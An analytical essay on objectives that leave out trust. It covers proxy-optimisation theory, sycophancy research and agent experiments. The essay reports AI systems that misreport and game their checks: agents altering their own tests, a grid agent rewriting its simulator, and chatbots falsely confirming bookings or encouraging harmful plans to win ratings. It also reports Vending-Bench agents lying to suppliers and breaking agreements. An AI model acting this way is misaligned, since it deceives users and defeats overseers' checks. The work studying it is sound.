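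Ending at the floor is not always a disaster, because the floor might still be acceptable to the human. The main theorem therefore needs two conditions. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility. (Formally, for every level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, ignoring the floors.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, there is some floor low enough that optimising the proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to that level or below. This holds whichever attributes the human puts in the proxy and whatever method the robot uses to optimise it.

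Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Suppose utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality alone, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each of these and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version from a start with high diversity and well-being, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

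### Ten units of effort

This invented example shows where the phrase "arbitrarily low" comes from. A shop has ten units of effort to divide between sales (a) and honest dealing (b), but its software counts only a. The table gives the shop's true utility under two assumptions about what the owner values.

| Sales (a) | Honest dealing (b) | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
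| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

The even split is best in both columns, but the software moves down the table in both because it maximises a. With square roots, the loss reaches at most 1.31, about 29% of the best value. With logarithms, each tenfold cut in b adds roughly 2.3 to the loss, which grows without limit as b approaches zero.

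The software has the same objective and behaves the same way in both cases, which differ only in how bad things become as honest dealing runs out. Leaving an attribute out of the objective is therefore not enough to make the loss unlimited. The attribute must also be able to fall so far that no gain elsewhere could make up for it. An ordinary shop is probably closer to the square-root column, since its customers can go elsewhere.

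### How far the theorem reaches

The philosopher Sven Neth makes a similar criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Neth's example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, each with a floor of zero, and a proxy that counts only happiness. Optimising the proxy always ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can do harm with those functions too, as the square-root column shows. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the decline takes.

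More important for trust, the model assumes that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees resources for the ones that count, but in practice honest dealing often brings in sales. Suppose the sales that the shop's software counts are a^0.8 × b^0.2. The software will then put two units into honest dealing without being told to, and true utility in the square-root case will be 4.24, close to the best possible 4.47. The theorem applies when b adds nothing to sales, for example because customers can't tell honest dealing from dishonest. This matches the result for repeated games, where betrayal benefits the betrayer most when victims seldom notice it.

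Adding every attribute to the objective does not remove the problem, because the weights can still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weights them wrongly, the plan that scores best on its objective can be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. In the shop, software that maximises √a + 0.1√b gives honest dealing a tenth of its proper weight and, as a result, only about 1% of the effort. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives of this kind exist whenever some efficient outcome is bad for the human, but they don't estimate how likely a designer is to end up with one.

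Mistakenly rewarding a means to the goal can also have a large effect, even when the reward is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward for reaching its goal but then has to wait a long time before it can receive any more. If a designer adds a reward one-twentieth as large for reaching a stepping stone on the way, the agent does better by staying at the stepping stone and collecting the small reward repeatedly.

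Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a fixed objective would need for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. The designer must identify a safe outcome and many alternatives in case the first is out of reach. For software that manages a company's code, they suggest one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is too pessimistic for most human preferences. They relax this assumption only by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the objective would still need a very large amount of information. But they also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do some good with a crude proxy.

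### Health-care costs as a proxy for illness

Kuipers's health-care example shows how a reasonable proxy can harm one group of people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. This help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict costs. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost is attractive because it summarises a person's needs efficiently and many data sets already contain it.

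The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care had cost $1,801 less per year. If the software had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically selected, instead of 17.7%. Doctors could override the software's ranking, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

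Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. Some studies trace that distrust partly to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. If distrust kept people away from doctors, it also lowered their predicted costs, and so made them less likely to get help.

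The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. These results are strong evidence that a convenient proxy can do serious harm even when it looks accurate. They are not evidence of exploitation, because the software did not search for ways to take advantage of anyone. The study also did not measure whether the bias changed patients' trust.

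### Why trust is easy to leave out

The developers could improve the software because hospitals already recorded diagnoses. The bookshop has no comparable record of how much its customers trust it. In the recommender example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe advertising revenue as straightforward to measure and community well-being as "extremely challenging". Trust is similarly hard to measure. The shop records each sale automatically, but to learn whether customers trust it, someone has to ask them or watch what risks they take.

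Timing probably makes the omission worse, because the income from selling customers' records arrives long before any damage to trust. A designer who tests the software on a few months of data will see the income but miss most of the damage.

Much of the loss also falls on other businesses, as in the tragedy of the commons that Kuipers describes, so even a designer with perfect records of the shop's own dealings would count only part of the damage. These arguments about incentives don't establish how often designers leave trust out, but they suggest that someone who includes only what is easy to measure, quick to change and relevant to their own accounts will usually omit it.

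### Why people become targets

In the examples so far, trust has suffered as a side effect, because the agent used the resources for something else. An agent can also raise its score by tampering with whatever produces it, as the teacher does by changing marks. Marklund and colleagues imagine software that runs a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then rewrites the simulator so that it still passes the tests.

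In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought the models they tested were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but expected that later systems might do so. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of AI agents that alter the tests for their own code to improve their benchmark scores.

The score often comes from people's ratings, clicks or purchases. Changing what those people believe, want or notice then changes the score, just as rewriting the simulator does. Suppose an hour spent improving a service brings in two more good ratings, while an hour spent flattering customers brings in five. An agent that counts only good ratings will choose flattery because it brings in more of them per hour, though the agent has no special interest in customers' minds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the same conclusion about AI systems that learn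 from human judgements, but presents it as an inference that the existing experiments on proxies do not themselves establish. Experiments with chatbots test this inference more directly.

People who trust the agent may be the easiest to influence, because they check less of what it tells them. If the objective omits trust, the agent has no reason to spare these people, and it may influence them first because doing so is easy.

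### Two remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the decline. One is to make the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level while improving the others. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot has to protect things nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. The requirement may also leave little that the robot can improve. If the shop already uses all ten units of effort, holding honest dealing constant holds sales constant too. And if trust is already low when the software starts, this rule will keep it low.

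The other remedy is for the human to revise the objective repeatedly, or switch the robot off. In the worst case, revision doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot never wastes resources. At each stage, the human should include in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Small improvements in the proxy then also increase the human's utility, provided the human updates the proxy often enough.

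Suppose the shop starts with one unit of effort on sales and nine on honest dealing. In the square-root case, this split has a true utility of 4.00. Extra effort does more good in sales at this point, so software that counts only sales helps for a while. True utility rises to 4.47 at the even split, and the owner should stop the software there. If the owner waits until sales have nine units and honest dealing has one, true utility falls back to 4.00. The owner has to notice the change in time, which is hard if customers take a year to discover what the shop has done.

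In the model, combining the two remedies would lead to the best possible outcome, but it requires the assumptions of both. Marklund and colleagues also regard continual correction as promising, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Continual correction depends on the human remaining free to change the objective and able to judge when to do so. An agent that can raise its score by influencing people might influence the person responsible for correcting it.

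## Chatbots trained for approval

Chatbot users supply part of the score used in training. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used these ratings to train later versions. If flattering answers get more thumbs-up than frank ones, this training will make flattery more common even if nobody at the company wants it. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or affirming them more than the facts justify.

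### How a rating changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbots. It takes a model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each one.

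Developers often get the signal for what people like from a reward model, a second system that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. A common formula for turning those choices into rewards, known as Bradley–Terry, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward for a response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when the people choosing have a slight taste for agreement. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each response is proportional to

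old probability × e^(βr)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, agreement earns about 0.41 more reward. The trained model then agrees 39% of the time with β at 1, 76% with β at 5, and 96% with β at 10, even though the raters' preference was only 60 to 40. This kind of training amplifies an existing habit, so a model that never agreed with the false claim would not start. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models then drifted towards it.

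Chatbots may learn more of their sycophancy before they are trained on ratings than from the ratings themselves. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example responses, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers, who choose the example responses, may bear more of the responsibility than users do. This is good evidence that ratings are not the only cause. It is weaker evidence about companies that keep retraining a model on live ratings from their own users, because these three models learned from fixed sets of preferred and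 rejected responses.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what training on live ratings might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times. Other language models played the users and produced the ratings, because repeating the cycle with real people would have been expensive and, in some situations, possibly unethical.

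In one of the four situations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them, so it learned to do so. In another, users asked for help booking a flight but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. When users were unsure whether to try something like smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. When they asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

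It is unlikely that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave good ratings only to sound advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, and their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This won approval from both groups, which treating everyone the same way would not have done. The model could distinguish between them even when the notes did not explicitly call a user gullible.

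This comes close to the exploitation that concerns Kuipers, because the chatbot gained its extra ratings from people who depended on it and were the least likely to question its advice. The damage would also be easy to miss in an average, because 98% of conversations look fine. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and its scores were no different from before training.

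The researchers tried two ways of preventing the problem. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into each round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also used a separate language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filtering model was worse at detecting.

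The users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them. Williams and colleagues admit that their set-up for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. The experiments do show that a chatbot trained with a simple method will learn to identify such people if they exist and if their messages distinguish them from other users. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from real evaluators had similar effects where less was at stake.

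### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said the new version had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So the objective still included things other than approval, but they counted for less, and as with the restaurant agent in the previous section, the wrong weights were enough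 to cause problems.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

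The test on real users was weaker evidence than it appeared, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a measure whether it is useful or just flatters people. The expert testers were judging something other than approval, and their unease turned out to be justified.

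OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release.

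OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Its account does confirm that something like the simulated result happened with real users, whose ratings did not reveal the problem. But the flattery was blatant enough for OpenAI to notice in three days. Milder flattery could last much longer, and it was common in the chatbots that companies had not withdrawn.

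### Advice about other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) measured how often eleven widely used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did.

Some of the test cases were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked posts where the forum's verdict was yes. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one about a visitor who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention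 to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, which included lying about when a document was sent and copying a former supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how such answers affect people, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. One of these also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right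 and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much the supportive replies changed these ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
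| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the live chat about real conflicts, which is the closest to ordinary use, probably because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Neither the warmth of the wording nor the supposed author affected either outcome, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. Those who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

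Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues used a scale that separates trust in a system's capability from trust in its integrity, roughly the "can-do" and "will-do" sides of trustworthiness described earlier. In the live chat and the wording experiment, supportive replies raised trust in capability by 6 to 8% and trust in integrity by 6 to 9%. Participants also rated the quality of those replies 9 to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions.

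### Why the ratings miss the harm

A developer who compared the two chatbots by quality ratings, trust or intention to return would choose the flattering one. The harm falls mainly on the friend or partner who doesn't get an apology, and that person never rates the conversation. Users could report the problem if they noticed it, but they are less likely to notice because flattery leaves them more certain that they behaved well. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment on human and AI authorship, the more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more the flattery affected them.

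Kuipers expects people to withdraw trust from an agent that exploits them, but here trust rose as the advice got worse. As in repeated games, betrayal benefits the betrayer most when victims seldom notice it. Users may almost never notice bad advice that feels like good advice, so they will not punish it, and a developer who trains on their reactions will reward it. Asking users how much they trust the chatbot would not help, since those answers also moved in the wrong direction.

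None of the three experiments measured trust between people. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants whether they trusted the other person less, and did not contact the other person. A friend who never gets an apology may well become less trusting, but this is a guess about what happens after the experiment.

### Objections to the experiments

In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with human answers, arguing that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social interactions and that people are likely to be sycophantic too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the letter and the reply. Cheng and colleagues answered that someone with no stake in a conflict is a reasonable standard for advice about it, and that judgments from paid online workers had given similar results. They accepted that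 nobody knows how the models would compare with a user's close friends. Meng's objection matters for the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it does not affect the experiments, which compared one reply with another.

A more serious difficulty is that participants who didn't receive support received disapproval, and no group got a neutral answer or no advice. The fall of 28%, for example, is the gap between people told they were right and people told they were wrong. Some of it may have arisen because the criticism made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

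A later experiment suggests that the comparison matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Science study, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the two results can both be right.

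The Science experiments recorded participants' stated intentions straight after one conversation and did not follow up to see who apologised. For the real conflicts, nobody knew whether the participant had been at fault, and a person who has done nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. All the participants lived in the United States, and the models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now old.

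### Whether newer models flatter less

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that newer models show sycophancy rates near zero on simple questions designed to catch earlier models agreeing with a user's mistakes, though it used only a few responses for each type of question. Sycophancy still appears in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models over five exchanges, for instance by insisting or by mentioning how upset they were. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Of these failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The conversations were designed to be difficult, so these rates do not represent everyday use.

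Pulipaka and colleagues also found that developers can change a model's behaviour considerably with instructions alone. Telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its failures from 27% to 3%. But in a separate set of conversations about users' feelings, it ignored or misrepresented what the user had said 15% of the time, up from about 1%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 8% without making the model colder. The researchers wrote those instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

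There is little sign that chatbots are becoming steadily less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. Every model offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend in either direction after 2024. Within Google's Gemini family, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in the 2.0 generation to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Most researchers in this area send questions to the models through a programming interface. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), that can give different results from the app that ordinary users see.

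### Whether the effects reach real decisions and last

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is the best evidence against the fear that sycophantic chatbots drive people further apart. The 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to someone else and what to forecast for the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before everyone made a real choice. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had not. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the two sides would move further apart.

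Their explanation is that the chatbot also gave useful information, and that people discount flattery when they are used to it. When they instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the convergence almost disappeared. Participants also found that version slightly less useful and were a little less keen to use it again, so more flattery does not always win more approval. But few of these decisions resemble a quarrel with a friend, where the user's conduct is in question and the chatbot has only the user's account.

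People seem to like flattery more in personal matters. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on a problem of their own, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with one of these chatbots. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes. The two groups spent similar amounts of time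 with other people and felt about as well understood by them. The researchers chose dilemmas where uncritical support could do harm, so the average conversation with a chatbot may have less effect. Nobody yet knows whether the difference in satisfaction grows or fades over months of use, or whether friends and family notice any change.

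## Agents told to make money or win an audience

Money is as easy to measure as approval. A person can tell an AI agent to make as much of it as possible without saying how, and may then profit from dishonest methods they never asked for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how many people would take that opportunity.

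### A dial from accuracy to profit

The experiments, which Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants see a die roll in private and report the result, earning one US cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, someone willing to lie can earn 60 cents, while an honest person would expect about 35.

In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls. The rest had to have a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

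| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine, explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Machine, examples | Chose training data in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always 6 | about 50% |
| Machine, goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

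A second study let 801 participants choose whether to use the machine. About half did, regardless of the type of instruction it took, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the misreporting to the machine. Kuipers treats a missing trust term mostly as a modelling mistake, but most of these participants turned the dial away from a setting for full accuracy, so some people may find an objective attractive because it leaves out honesty.

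The researchers had to define honesty separately for each kind of instruction, which could have exaggerated the differences, but their main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead. The stakes were tiny, and the extra money came from the researchers, not from anyone who had trusted the participant.

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote instructions this way, about a quarter asked for some cheating, a share similar to that found with explicit rules. They asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. Some only hinted at it, such as one who told the machine to do what it thought right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad" (quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, 2025).

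The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied with such requests. The researchers also ran a tax task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. An employer with a dishonest plan usually needs the cooperation of employees, some of whom will refuse, and machines that comply remove that obstacle.

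Adding a warning to the instructions reduced cheating. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition at the end of the user's message: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." But whoever writes such a rule has to know in advance which lie to forbid. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the compliance rates may not describe current systems, though the results about people should hold for longer.

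### Training on an audience's choices

Competition for an audience can encourage dishonesty even when nobody wants it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different life stories, and each reader chose the version they preferred. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most readers chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments on both versions. After training, GPT-4o checked the models' messages for false claims and other harms.

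According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The 6.3% figure means that the trained model's pitches beat the original model's in about 56.3% of comparisons, where two equally good models would each win 50%. It does not measure a rise in sales. The figures for harm are relative increases, and most of the starting rates were low. The table gives the underlying numbers for models trained with text feedback.

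| Task and harm | Model | Wins against original model | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
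| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them contained disinformation. Averaged over the two models, the share rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. An editor commenting on Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6% figure.

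The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the harms come from Qwen. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

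Harm still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, so the direction of the results is fairly consistent. It is less clear that the models had to deceive to win. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches did no better than before, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. After text feedback, Llama's pitches won about 59 more comparisons per thousand, but only about three more pitches per thousand contained a misrepresentation. Even if each of those had turned a loss into a win, deception would explain about a twentieth of the gain. GPT-4o may have missed some false claims, but most of the gain probably came from better writing, and a seller who removed the false pitches might keep most of it.

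El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. El and Zou did not run a similar test for elections or social media, or follow buyers to see how they felt once the product arrived.

### Running a vending machine

A model that writes only one message has few chances to exploit anyone. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

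Every refund therefore lowers the agent's score. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the things that affect sales, but not how the agent has treated earlier customers, so refusing a refund may not reduce its later sales. Some of the simulated suppliers also try to cheat the agent.

In the arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately. In July 2026, Andon Labs put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in competition. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report, the agents were all buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales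 fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation and then matched its price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. The management acknowledged reports but never acted on them.

This is close to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day, all of whom buy the cheapest bottle. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. A machine that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60. If the others match it the next day and the price falls no further, each makes $19.20. The first machine to cut its price therefore gains $38.10 in one day and then loses 30 cents a day, which would take about four months to cancel the gain. To maintain trust, the agents would have had to resist that temptation every day.

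Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements, far more than the other models, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. The model also told suppliers about better offers that did not exist and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

The broken truces are evidence that these agents will betray a partner for money, but they are a poor example of harm to society. The agents had agreed to fix prices, and customers paid less because the agreement failed. Lying to suppliers and refusing refunds fit Kuipers's concern better, because they hurt people outside the agreement.

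On the day of the July arena, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with the company's more capable Claude Fable 5. This is compatible with the arena's findings, because Fable 5 had already lied and fixed prices in Vending-Bench in June.

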